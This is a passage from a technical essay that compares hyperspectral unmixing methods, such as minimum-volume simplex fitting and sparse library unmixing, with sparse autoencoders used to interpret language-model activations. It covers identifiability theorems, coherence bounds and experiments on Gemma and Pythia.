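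People can also interpret many of the components. To check 127 labels that were given high confidence in the first round of annotation, a second expert wrote new prompts that should or should not activate each component. The expert found 121 labels supported and the other six partly supported.

These results show that a method that needs little compute can find useful directions, but they don't show that those directions are the network's features. None of the tests could compare them with the true features, and ICA and SAEs agree only partly. In Liu and Han's sample of ICA components, the median cosine similarity to the nearest SAE atom ranged from 0.42 to 0.44 across models. ICA also returns at most one component per dimension, so if a layer holds more features than dimensions, some must be missing from the result or blended together.

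### The smallest simplex around the data

The sum-to-one constraint that defeats ICA also gives pixel data a shape that can reveal the endmembers. Craig (1994), in *Minimum-volume transforms for remotely sensed data*, observed that scatter plots of two bands tend to be triangular and those of three bands pyramidal, spreading out from the dark point, which is the sensor's reading for a target without illumination. Craig proposed new axes through this point that fit the data tightly. Most later researchers apply this idea by finding the smallest-volume simplex that encloses every pixel and taking its corners as the endmembers.

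If e₁, …, eᵣ are the candidate corners and Ē is the matrix with columns e₁ − eᵣ, …, eᵣ₋₁ − eᵣ, the task is to minimize

√det(ĒᵀĒ) / (r − 1)!

while keeping all the pixels inside. N-FINDR, by contrast, looks for the largest simplex whose corners are pixels. When the scene has a pure pixel for every endmember, both give the same answer.

The enclosing simplex can still be right without pure pixels if enough pixels lie on each of its sides. A pixel that contains no water, for example, lies on the side opposite the water corner. The pixels on each side fix its position, and the corners are where the sides meet. Minimizing the volume stops the sides from drifting outwards.

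Finding the smallest enclosing simplex doesn't help when there are only two materials. The simplex is then a line segment whose "sides" are its end points, so the smallest one around a set of soil and grass pixels runs from the purest grass pixel to the purest soil pixel. If the purest soil pixel is 80% soil, this method returns the same wrong soil endmember as a vertex search.

Finding the smallest simplex is hard in practice. *On Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2021) notes that Craig's paper left it unclear how exactly to solve the problem. It is also NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that finds the exact minimum quickly for every dataset is unlikely to exist. Two well-known approximations are MVSA (minimum volume simplex analysis) and SISAL (simplex identification via split augmented Lagrangian). The idea behind both is to search for the inverse of the endmember matrix. After reducing the pixels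 to r dimensions, let Q = E⁻¹. The abundances of a pixel x are then simply Qx, and the volume of the simplex is proportional to 1/|det Q|. The smallest simplex is therefore the one with the largest |det Q| for which

Qx ≥ 0 and the entries of Qx sum to 1, for every pixel x.

These constraints are linear in the unknown Q, which makes them easy to handle. The determinant is nonlinear in Q, so MVSA solves a series of simpler problems, each approximating the original near the current estimate of Q.

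An enclosing simplex has to enclose the faulty pixels too. Suppose that good pixels fill a triangle and one bad pixel lies outside the middle of a side, with an abundance of −0.1 for the material at the opposite vertex. The smallest triangle that encloses all the pixels has an area 21% larger than the true one, however many good pixels there are.

Bioucas-Dias (2009), in *A Variable Splitting Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Linear Spectral Unmixing*, dealt with this by turning the non-negativity constraint into a cost. SISAL minimizes

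−log|det Q| + λ × (total size of all negative abundances),

while still requiring abundances to sum to 1. A stray pixel can now stay outside if enclosing it would enlarge the simplex too much. The analyst has to choose λ. If it is very large, SISAL returns to the strict criterion, and if it is too small, the simplex cuts into good data.

Bioucas-Dias motivated SISAL with a geometric argument that left out noise. *SISAL Revisited* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) later showed that SISAL also approximates a statistical method that models noise. The paper also proved that SISAL can be guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, where no small change improves the result to first order. That point need not be the smallest simplex overall.

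### How pure the pixels have to be

Simulations had long suggested that the smallest enclosing simplex could recover endmembers without pure pixels, but nobody had explained how mixed the pixels could be. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) answered this in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, using two measures of purity. Both depend on the length of a pixel's abundance vector, ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + aᵣ²), which is 1 for a pure pixel and smallest, at 1/√r, when all r materials have equal shares.

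The best purity ρ is the length of the longest abundance vector in the scene. A single very pure pixel makes ρ high, even if the other materials appear only in heavy mixtures.

The uniform purity γ corrects for that. Removing every point farther than some distance t from the origin cuts the corners off the full simplex of possible abundances. γ is the largest t, up to 1, for which the remaining region fits inside the convex hull of the scene's abundance vectors. It is high only if the pixels reach far enough towards every corner. It never exceeds ρ, and γ = 1 means every endmember has a pure pixel.

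For three or more endmembers, Lin and colleagues proved two results:

- If the smallest enclosing simplex is unique and correct, then ρ > 1/√(r − 1).
- If γ > 1/√(r − 1), then the smallest enclosing simplex is unique and correct.

The threshold comes from the largest ball that fits inside the abundance simplex. This ball touches each side at its centre, where one material is absent and the other r − 1 have equal shares, so the abundance vector there has length 1/√(r − 1). If ρ is no greater than this, all the pixels lie inside the ball, and the simplex can be rotated about its centre and still contain them. Every rotated version has the same volume, so the criterion does not determine which one is correct. If γ is greater than the threshold, the region enclosed by the pixels extends beyond the ball towards the corners, and a rotated simplex would cut off part of it.

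Any pixel with more than 2/r of a single material has an abundance vector longer than the threshold. That share is 67% for three materials, 40% for five and 20% for ten, so the requirement on best purity quickly becomes easy to meet as the number of materials grows. The uniform condition is more demanding than the falling threshold suggests. For the hull to surround a region that touches a side, pixels must lie exactly on that side, and at least r − 1 of them are needed to cover a patch around its centre. In a scene with ten materials, every material must therefore be absent from at least nine pixels. That's plausible for water but less so for a material that is present nearly everywhere. Lin and colleagues note that even computing γ for a given set of pixels is NP-hard.

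They also give a condition that is easier to picture. Suppose that for every ordered pair of materials, some pixel contains only those two, and the first makes up more than half of it. With four or more materials, this is enough to identify the endmembers. With three, the larger share must exceed 2/3.

The theorems assume that there is no noise, that the analyst knows r, and that the endmembers are linearly independent, which guarantees the affine independence that a simplex needs. They also apply only to the true smallest simplex, which an algorithm may not find. Under these assumptions, simulation results agree with the theorems. Lin and colleagues mixed spectra from a US Geological Survey library into 1,000 pixels at a time, discarded pixels above a chosen purity, and ran one algorithm on 50 random scenes per setting. The error was zero when the purity limit was above 1/√(r − 1) and non-zero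 otherwise.

### Two triangles around one hexagon

A scene of soil, grass and water might contain six kinds of pixel, whose abundances are the six orderings of (0.8, 0.2, 0). None is pure. The best purity is √(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.825, and the uniform purity is about 0.812. Both exceed the threshold for three endmembers, 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, so the smallest enclosing triangle has soil, grass and water at its corners. A vertex search would have to choose three of the six mixtures as endmembers.

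The main alternative is an upside-down triangle. No abundance in the six pixels exceeds 0.8, so the three lines where one abundance equals 0.8 form another triangle around them. Its corners are the orderings of (0.8, 0.8, −0.6), and its sides are 1.4 times as long as the true triangle's. Its area is therefore 1.96 times as large, so it is not the smallest enclosing triangle.

If the abundances are instead the six orderings of (2/3, 1/3, 0), the pixels form a regular hexagon. The upside-down triangle with corners at the orderings of (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) has sides as long as the true triangle's. Both triangles enclose the hexagon and have the same area, so the smallest enclosing triangle is no longer unique. Uniform purity is exactly at the threshold. Best purity, at √5/3 ≈ 0.745, is still above it, so high best purity alone does not guarantee a unique smallest triangle.

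The two solutions give very different maps. A pixel with abundances (a₁, a₂, a₃) in the true triangle has abundances (2/3 − a₁, 2/3 − a₂, 2/3 − a₃) in the other. For example, a pixel that is two-thirds soil, one-third grass and no water has abundances (0, 1/3, 2/3) of the three invented materials. Both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, with non-negative abundances that sum to one. Only outside knowledge could show which is right. For instance, a negative reflectance in one of the invented spectra would rule out the invented triangle.

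With slightly more mixing, the smallest enclosing triangle is the wrong one. When the pixels' mixing proportions are the orderings of (0.6, 0.4, 0), the upside-down triangle has 64% of the true triangle's area.

Whether pixels lie on the sides of the true triangle also matters. If the purest pixels are the three orderings of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and all the others are mixtures of these, the smallest enclosing triangle has those three pixels as its corners. This is the same undersized triangle that N-FINDR finds. The best purity is 0.812, well above the threshold, but every pixel contains some of every material, so none lies on a side of the true triangle.

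This helps to explain why NMF-QMV, which also fits a small simplex around the data, did well on the simulated scene of Rasti and colleagues but badly in the comparison by Garrett and colleagues, most of whose scenes were real images. Real pixels contain noise and faulty readings, materials vary, and the spectra of mixed materials don't always add. Fitting a simplex inside the data works less well when pure pixels are missing, but fitting one around the data depends on the extreme pixels that the linear model describes worst. Lin and colleagues left the effect of noise to future work.

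### Belief states: network activations that sum to one

Some quantities in a network may meet the sum-to-one constraint after all. A probability distribution is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and keeping track of probabilities would likely help a model predict text.

The cleanest examples come from hidden Markov models, in which a process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer sees only the tokens. To predict the next token as well as possible, the observer needs the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Researchers call this set of probabilities the belief state.

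Suppose a process has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.8 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.1 each. In each state it emits the matching token with probability 0.8 and each other token with probability 0.1. Before seeing any tokens, an observer believes the three states are equally likely, or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After the token "a", the belief becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The process may move before the next token, so the belief becomes less certain, at (0.66, 0.17, 0.17). If the next token is "b", the observer multiplies these numbers by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about (0.30, 0.62, 0.08). Each string of tokens leads to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state.

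According to Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Shai and colleagues (2024) found such simplices in the residual stream of transformers trained on tokens from hidden Markov models. The corners corresponded to hidden states, and the position within the simplex encoded the belief. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) extended this work. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the activations for certainty about each state, then the relevant part of an activation is

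b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + b₃v₃,

where the b's are the beliefs. This is the linear mixing model with beliefs as abundances, including the sum-to-one constraint that ordinary features lack.

Craig's criterion would also not be exact in this example. Because the process can always move and every state can emit every token, the belief after any token gives each state a probability of at least 0.0125. So no belief is a pure pixel or lies on a side of the true triangle. A triangle with 93% of the true area encloses all the beliefs, so the smallest enclosing triangle is at most that large. The error is small in this case but grows with the uncertainty about the hidden states.

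### A search in Gemma-2-9B

Nobody knows in advance which hidden states, if any, a language model tracks when it reads ordinary text. Levinson searched for simplices in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, starting from a public SAE with 16,384 atoms. Levinson first grouped atoms that together span a low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 groups and once into 768, and for each group summed only the contributions of its atoms to the activation. Levinson then fitted simplices with two to seven corners to these sums using AANet, a neural-network version of archetypal analysis, and looked for the number of corners beyond which the fit improved little.

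As a trial run, Levinson had applied the procedure to a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, three of which had three states, like the one above. It found a separate group for each process. On average, a linear fit from the group explained 61% of the variance in the true belief state, ranging from 31% to 89%. This is good evidence that the groups contained the right information, but it doesn't test where the corners are, because a linear fit can undo any stretching or shrinking of the triangle.

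In Gemma, 13 groups of atoms looked enough like simplices to be worth testing. Eleven appeared to be triangles and two tetrahedra, with 4 to 26 atoms in each. For comparison, Levinson divided the atoms into random groups of matching sizes. Three of these passed the same screening and served as null clusters.

A simplex can appear even when there is no mixture. If several atoms each respond to a different range of the same variable, together they can cover a triangular region even though one atom already contains everything useful for prediction. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. The main test for it was whether position in the simplex predicts the model's next token better than the best single atom in the group does. For each of the 50 tokens whose probability varied most, Levinson fitted the token's log-probability from the simplex coordinates, and then from each atom separately. Levinson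 then compared the variance explained, separately for text positions near the corners and in the interior.

Three of the 13 groups passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed in both places, so five passed at least once. None of the three null clusters passed in either place.

Levinson treats this contrast as the central result and as preliminary evidence of real structure. The evidence is weak because there are only three null clusters. If five of the 16 clusters passed at random, all three null clusters would fail about 29% of the time. The null clusters were also mostly bigger, with 17, 47 and 51 atoms, and the best single atom is more likely to come out ahead when there are more atoms to choose from. The tiny p-values for individual clusters, some below 10⁻¹⁵, don't address this, because they compare tokens within a cluster, not real clusters with random ones.

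The test also favors the simplex, because a position in a triangle takes two numbers to describe and a single atom supplies only one. Any group that carries two useful numbers could therefore beat its best atom, even if those numbers aren't shares of a mixture. For a triangle, a stricter test would compare the simplex with the best pair of atoms.

Levinson also tried to push the model from one corner towards another by adding a vector to its activations. One language model had written a description of each corner, and another judged whether the steered model's continuation matched the target corner's description. Eight real clusters had descriptions reliable enough for this test. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, while the null clusters scored from 0.150 to 0.358. Only one real cluster scored higher than the best null cluster.

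The corners of that cluster seem to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. It is also the only cluster that did well in both the prediction and the steering tests, but no other cluster could have, because the other four that passed the prediction test were not eligible for steering. Its second-person corner is also doubtful, since the judging model could rarely recognize text from it even without steering. Most of the near-corner examples were at this corner, and Levinson suspects that it represents a common default. The cluster with the clearest predictive advantage had no reliable description.

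Levinson doesn't claim to have shown that Gemma tracks belief states. To show that, researchers would need text whose hidden variable they know, as they do for a hidden Markov model. Hyperspectral researchers similarly need scenes with known abundances.

### Why the criterion fails for a whole dictionary

Levinson fitted three or four corners at a time, in small subspaces. Applying Craig's criterion to a whole dictionary would mean finding the K atoms that enclose all the activations in the smallest volume. This fails for an overcomplete dictionary with at least m + 2 atoms in m dimensions. The matrix ĒᵀĒ has K − 1 rows and columns, but its rank can't exceed m, so its determinant and the volume are zero whatever the atoms are. For example, the pentagon of five features in a plane is a four-dimensional simplex flattened into two dimensions. Since every such dictionary has zero volume, minimizing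 volume can't distinguish between them.

Minimizing the volume of the atoms' convex hull doesn't solve the problem. In a plane, the hull of K atoms is a polygon with at most K corners. Once K is large enough, the smallest such polygon that encloses the data is the data's own convex hull, whose corners are individual activations, so the criterion reduces to a vertex search. It also doesn't constrain atoms inside the polygon, because moving them within it doesn't change its area.

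The missing sum-to-one constraint is less of an obstacle. Without it, non-negative strengths produce a cone that spreads out from zero, much as Craig's plots spread out from the dark point. We could look for the narrowest cone that contains all the activations. If a layer had no more features than dimensions, and the features' directions were linearly independent, sparsity would make this cone easier to find. Most activations would lack any given feature, so many would lie on the sides of the cone, where pixels are hard to find.

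Superposition removes those sides. The cone of the three features at 120° is the whole plane, as is the cone of any three directions that surround the origin, so none of these cones is narrower than another. Activations without feature 3 fill the entire wedge between w₁ and w₂ instead of lying on a line that could serve as a side. In a larger space, activations that lack one feature can also fill a region of full dimension, because the remaining features still span the space. Activations are confined to something flat only when fewer features are active than the space has dimensions. With one active feature they lie on a line, and with two they lie in a plane. To use that structure, a method has to assume that few features are active at once.

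## Picking a few spectra from a large library

In remote sensing, sparse unmixing assumes that each pixel is a sum of a few spectra from a library of measured spectra, and it searches for those few. Rasti and colleagues present it as an option for scenes too heavily mixed for the geometric methods, and most versions don't require the number of endmembers in advance. It is the branch of unmixing closest to superposition, because the library usually has more spectra than the sensor has bands.

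### Solving for the abundances

Let D now be the library, with one measured spectrum in each of its K columns. The model is x = Da + n, where nearly all of the K abundances in a are zero. The best-known method, SUnSAL, which Bioucas-Dias and Figueiredo introduced in 2010, minimizes

½‖x − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K), with every abundance ≥ 0.

This is essentially the SAE's objective with the dictionary held fixed. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm, because the abundances are non-negative. Counting the non-zero abundances would measure sparsity more directly, but finding the code with the fewest is NP-hard in general. The L1 version is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

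SUnSAL keeps two copies of the abundances. One copy, a, fits the pixel, and the other, u, obeys the constraint. A third vector, c, accumulates the disagreement between them. Each round computes

a ← (DᵀD + μI)⁻¹(Dᵀx + μ(u − c)),
u ← max(0, a + c − λ/μ),
c ← c + a − u,

where μ > 0 sets how strongly the copies pull on each other. The first line is a least-squares fit that stays near u. The second subtracts a fixed amount from every abundance and replaces negative results with zero, which is where the sparsity comes from. The rounds continue until the copies agree. The first line involves a K × K matrix, so the cost grows quickly with the size of the library.

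### Why the sum-to-one constraint disables the penalty

SUnSAL usually leaves out the sum-to-one constraint. If the abundances are non-negative and add up to 1, the penalty is λ for every permitted code, so it can't affect which code is best. The method then becomes fully constrained least squares, as *MiSiSUn* (Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders, 2026) points out. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Zhu, 2017) describes the same limitation in methods that learn the endmembers.

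A library of four spectra in three bands shows the problem:

s₁ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), s₂ = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), s₃ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), s₄ = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

These points are the corners of a square. A pixel that is 70% s₁ and 30% s₃ has the same spectrum, (0.26, 0.26, 0.4), as one that is 40% s₁, 30% s₂ and 30% s₄. The first code uses fewer materials, but the L1 penalty is the same for both because their abundances total 1. Some methods keep the sum-to-one constraint but replace the L1 penalty with the sum of the abundances, each raised to a power below 1. With square roots, the penalty is √0.7 + √0.3 = 1.38 for the first code and 1.73 for the second, which favors the sparser code. However, the problem is no longer convex, so an algorithm may stop at a poor solution.

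Dropping the constraint lets the L1 penalty affect the solution, but the penalty then falls on total cover. Suppose a pixel is entirely dark rock with the spectrum (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the library also contains two bright materials, (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.4). Mixing 12.5% of each bright material reproduces the pixel with a total of 0.25, so this wrong answer has a lower penalty than the correct one, whose total is 1. SAEs avoid this bias by giving all atoms the same length. Rasti and colleagues consider the constraint too rigid for real scenes, where noise and changes in the materials' spectra often violate it. Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders object that leaving it out violates the physics of the mixture, though they also cite simulations in which leaving it out often gave better results.

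### What coherence can guarantee

A sparse code is only useful if no other equally sparse code produces the same vector. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with at most k active atoms produce the same vector, their difference is a nonzero code with at most 2k active atoms that produces zero. This can't happen when the spark is greater than 2k, so a vector then has at most one code with k or fewer active atoms.

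In the square library, s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄ = 0 and any three spectra are linearly independent, so the spark is 4. The guarantee therefore covers pixels containing one material but not two. An equal mixture of s₁ and s₃ is identical to an equal mixture of s₂ and s₄, so no algorithm could tell from that pixel alone which pair is present.

Computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers often use mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms. (It has nothing to do with SUnSAL's μ.) Suppose that s atoms of length 1, each multiplied by some weight, add up to zero, and consider the atom with the largest weight. The other s − 1 atoms have to cancel it. Each overlaps with it by at most μ and has a weight no larger, so together they can cancel at most (s − 1)μ times that weight. This must be at least 1 times the weight, which means s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at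 least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The same condition guarantees that minimizing the L1 norm finds the right code from noise-free data, provided all atoms have the same length.

Rasti and colleagues used a library of 240 spectra with 188 bands each. Its two closest spectra, mentioned earlier, are 4.44° apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.997, so the bound is (1 + 1/0.997)/2 ≈ 1.0015. This guarantees recovery only for pixels with one material, which don't need unmixing. A guarantee for two materials would require a coherence below 1/3, which means every pair of spectra would have to be more than 70.5° apart. Even the soil and grass in the earlier example are only 27° apart.

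### Why it works on real libraries

The coherence bound depends only on the two most similar spectra in the library, even if neither material is in the scene. The spark reflects more of the library's structure and can give a much higher limit. If every set of 188 spectra from the 240 is linearly independent, the spark is 189, and a noise-free pixel has at most one code that uses 94 or fewer materials. That limit is far too optimistic for real data, because noise can make nearly dependent spectra impossible to tell apart.

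Both guarantees also allow negative abundances, and ruling those out can make the code unique without any penalty. Suppose a pixel contains only s₁ and s₂ from the square library. If we score every spectrum by its second band minus half its third, s₁ and s₂ score 0, while s₃ and s₄ score 0.2. The pixel scores 0, so it can't contain any s₃ or s₄, because cancelling their positive scores would require a negative abundance. The code is therefore unique for any proportions of s₁ and s₂, even though the two have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The same argument applies to any set of materials that lies on a side of the cone formed by the whole library. It doesn't apply to mixtures of s₁ and s₃, which pass through the cone's interior.

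Neighbouring pixels can help with those. Collaborative sparse unmixing takes the Euclidean length of each library spectrum's list of abundances across all pixels and penalizes the sum of these lengths. This favours explaining the whole scene with the same few spectra. Suppose one pixel is an equal mixture of s₁ and s₃, which on its own is ambiguous, and another is 70% s₁ and 30% s₃. Explaining both with s₁ and s₃ gives a penalty of 1.44, the lowest possible value. If the first pixel used s₂ and s₄ instead, the penalty would be 2, so the second pixel resolves the ambiguity in the first. The penalty may discourage including a material present in only a few pixels, so some versions apply it within small neighbourhoods. Other methods favour smooth abundance maps or first divide the image into segments, which can blur real detail. In the *MiSiSUn* experiments, a method that began with segmentation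 produced oversmoothed maps.

Group penalties can also apply to the library. The analyst sorts similar spectra into groups, and the method penalizes each group it uses as well as individual spectra. This makes high coherence within a group less harmful, provided the groups are sensible.

Pruning removes spectra from the library before or during the search. The simplest version discards one of any two spectra separated by a small angle, which lowers the coherence and speeds up the computation. But the angle ignores brightness, so pruning can discard a material whose spectrum is a scaled copy of another's. A more selective version keeps only the library spectra closest to the subspace that contains the scene's pixels, which has r dimensions if the scene has r materials. Rasti and colleagues advise caution when the scene is noisy or has many endmembers. This second version has no counterpart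 in a superposed layer, because the activations can span every dimension, and then even a direction that the network never uses would lie in their subspace.

All these methods need a library that matches the image, and measuring a new one is slow and expensive. Zhu notes that the same material can have different spectra in different sensors, that the atmosphere alters spectra, and that sensors cover different wavelengths. The Samson image, for example, has 156 bands between 401 and 889 nanometres, while Cuprite, an image of a mineral site, has 224 between 370 and 2,480.

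### Building endmembers from the library

MiSiSUn, the 2026 method, relaxes the requirement that the library contain the exact endmembers. Like archetypal analysis, it builds each endmember as a weighted average, but from library spectra instead of pixels. If Y holds the pixels, it minimizes

½‖Y − DBA‖² + λ‖DB − M‖²,

where every column of M is the mean pixel. The columns of B and A are non-negative and sum to 1. The product DB contains the r endmembers, and the second term pulls them towards the centre of the data to keep their simplex small. The sum-to-one constraint is harmless here because the method doesn't rely on an L1 penalty. The analyst has to supply r, however.

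Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders tested it with a library of 498 spectra on simulated scenes of six materials. In one scene, no material covered more than 75% of any pixel, and about 89% of the pixels were identical background, an equal mix of all six. They report improvements of 1 to just over 3 decibels over other library-based methods. An improvement of 1 decibel means the error is 11% smaller, and 3 decibels means it is 29% smaller.

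The results on the Cuprite image are less clear. MiSiSUn's endmembers were on average 5.2° from the library spectra for five minerals, compared with 5.9°, 6.1° and 7.6° for three related methods. But this lead depends on one mineral, sphene, whose spectrum has few distinctive features. Without sphene, MiSiSUn averages 5.7°, while FaSUn, which uses the same model without the volume term, averages 3.5°. The library spectra are also an imperfect reference, because several are available for each mineral and the researchers chose those whose abundance maps best matched a geological map.

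MiSiSUn succeeds partly because it reduces 498 candidate spectra to r endmembers, leaving fewer unknowns than bands. A superposed layer can't be reduced this way, because its features outnumber its dimensions across the dataset, even if few are active at once.

### Coherence in learned dictionaries

An SAE has to learn its library from the data. Measurements of trained SAEs reveal more about typical pairs of atoms than about the worst pair. In SAEs trained on vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the inner products between atoms of the standard designs were sharply concentrated around zero. Typical pairs are therefore much less similar than in a spectral library, but the bound depends on the worst pair, the one with the largest absolute inner product. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries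 often contain an atom and its near opposite, which brings the coherence close to 1. Opposite atoms are redundant if codes can be negative, but an SAE with non-negative codes needs both, so here too the bound is overly pessimistic.

Even an ideal dictionary couldn't satisfy the bound at the settings researchers use. Under the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, K unit vectors in m dimensions have a coherence of at least √((K − m)/(m(K − 1))). For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, that is 0.033, so coherence can guarantee recovery of at most 15 active atoms, while Nelson and colleagues' SAEs use 40.

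A stronger tool is the restricted isometry property, which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse code, so different sparse codes can't produce nearly the same vector. For suitable random dictionaries, the number of dimensions this requires grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas coherence guarantees need it to grow with k². But nobody can check the property for a large trained dictionary, because there are too many combinations of atoms.

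It may be enough to consider the overlap between atoms that occur together. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured a dictionary's coherence as the largest total overlap between one atom and any r others. Among standard SAEs, ReLU SAEs had the most coherent dictionaries and TopK SAEs the least. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses atoms one at a time and subtracts each atom's contribution before choosing the next, had a dictionary even more coherent than the ReLU SAEs', but the atoms it selected for any one input overlapped little.

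### What the identifiability results prove

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, start from the spark. They assume that the data are exact sums of at most k atoms with non-negative strengths and that the true dictionary's spark exceeds 2k. Their training objective rewards the SAE for reconstructing well from only the first few atoms in its list, for every possible cut-off. They state that its best solution recovers the true atoms in order of frequency. The theorem also needs a condition it doesn't state, namely that the data contain enough different combinations of atoms. A single activation vector, for example, could be reconstructed perfectly by one atom pointing straight at it. (They also quote a shortcut for checking uniqueness, μ(k − 1) < 1, that is about twice as permissive as the classical bound. The square library satisfies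 it for k = 2, despite its ambiguous pixels.)

The toy experiment used 100,000 noise-free samples, each combining five of 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions. Such a dictionary almost certainly satisfies the spark condition, yet an ordinary SAE reached an average cosine similarity of only 0.479 to the true atoms, compared with 0.814 for the ordered version. The ordinary SAEs were closer to one another (0.572) than to the true atoms. So training can miss a unique right answer, and separate runs can make the same mistakes. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, ordering improved agreement between runs for the first thousand or so atoms but lowered it for the whole dictionary.

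Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that agreement between runs on Pythia-160M falls as the number of atoms or the number of active atoms increases, and rises with longer training. Recovery theory would lead us to expect the first two effects.

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs on both the dictionary and the codes. They prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different atoms. In their example, two pairs of atoms span the same plane, so either pair can represent any vector in it. Two SAEs could therefore learn identical dictionaries but identify different features in the same data. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two atoms' directions can vary independently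 of the similarity of their activation patterns, even with perfect reconstruction.

For a positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. They pool the active atoms of two random inputs and require the dictionary to roughly preserve lengths only for codes on such pools. They also assume that:

- both SAEs reconstruct almost every input to within a small error
- any given atom is sometimes the only one that two inputs have in common, and no two atoms always occur together
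- the strengths vary enough within each combination of atoms.

The two SAEs' dictionaries and codes then match, up to order and sign, within margins that shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. After a conference accepted the paper, the researchers translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and found that the last assumption was too weak. They strengthened it and repaired the proof.

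They also proposed three changes to the TopK SAE. The first allows negative strengths, the second adds a penalty that encourages the relaxed isometry property, and the third replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over several steps. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time. "Overlap" is the number of active atoms that two runs share, divided by the number active in either run.

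| | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| + negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| + isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| + multistep encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

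On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly stable, but the true strengths there were both positive and negative, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, all of the improvement came from allowing negative strengths. The isometry penalty undid part of it, and the full method had the lowest error but was less stable than the ordinary SAE. With 40 active atoms, an overlap of 0.631 means that two runs share about 31 of them, and 0.375 means about 22. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle. The theorem can't settle whether they are right, because its margins vanish only as the error approaches zero, and even the best of these SAEs left a squared error of 0.148 on vectors of length 1.

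### Known directions as a partial library

Remote sensing researchers can check their library against physical samples, but a neural network has no such samples and no list of its features. Agreement between runs is only a substitute for that check, so Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAEs recover the true features.

Researchers do know some directions, though. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to detect a named property, such as whether a text is in French. A network's last layer also has a weight vector for each class or word it can output, and Fel and colleagues compared SAE atoms with these vectors in an image classifier. One could fix such directions as columns of D and learn the remaining columns in training.

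A probe's direction may not be the right column for the library, however. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The readout that responds to feature 1 but not feature 2 is (1, −0.75), since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. It is a perfect probe for feature 1, but it points 37° away from the feature's direction. The same caution applies to the output weights, which are also readouts. The difference of means described earlier is a better candidate because it estimates the feature's own direction, as long as other features don't tend to occur with it.

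An incomplete library also produces false detections. If the library contained only feature 1, an activation with feature 2 alone at full strength would appear to contain feature 1 at strength 0.6. Remote sensing has the same problem when a mineral is missing from the library. To reduce these errors, the fixed columns would need to be supplemented with learned ones.

Known directions are probably more useful for testing a learned dictionary than for replacing one. A dictionary with no atom near a well-established direction has missed something that the activations contain. Judging an atom by whether it matches a known direction is a weaker test, because a probe can succeed on a property that the network never uses, and a linear probe can fail on one that is present. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. No linear probe can explain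 more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, but a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough.

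## Autoencoders in both fields

An autoencoder doesn't need a library of known components, because training finds the components and their weights in each input together. Researchers in both fields treat the columns of the trained decoder as the components, which are endmembers in remote sensing and feature directions in interpretability. The two designs differ most in the encoder, which is also the easiest part to replace after training.

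### Inside an unmixing autoencoder

The encoder takes a pixel's p reflectances and computes a score u for each of the r materials. A softmax converts the scores into abundances,

aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uᵣ)),

which are positive and add up to 1 whatever the scores are. The decoder is the linear mixing model, x̂ = Ea. Training adjusts the encoder and E together until x̂ is close to x. The columns of E are then the estimated endmembers.

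The softmax enforces both constraints, but it never outputs an exact zero, so every pixel appears to contain a trace of every material. Its input scores also don't change linearly with the shares. In a mixture of soil and grass, the two scores must be equal for a soil share of 50%. For a share of 70%, soil's score must be 0.85 higher than grass's, and the gap must be 2.20 for 90% and 4.60 for 99%. The share is a linear function of the spectrum, so the gap is a nonlinear one, and the encoder needs hidden layers to compute it.

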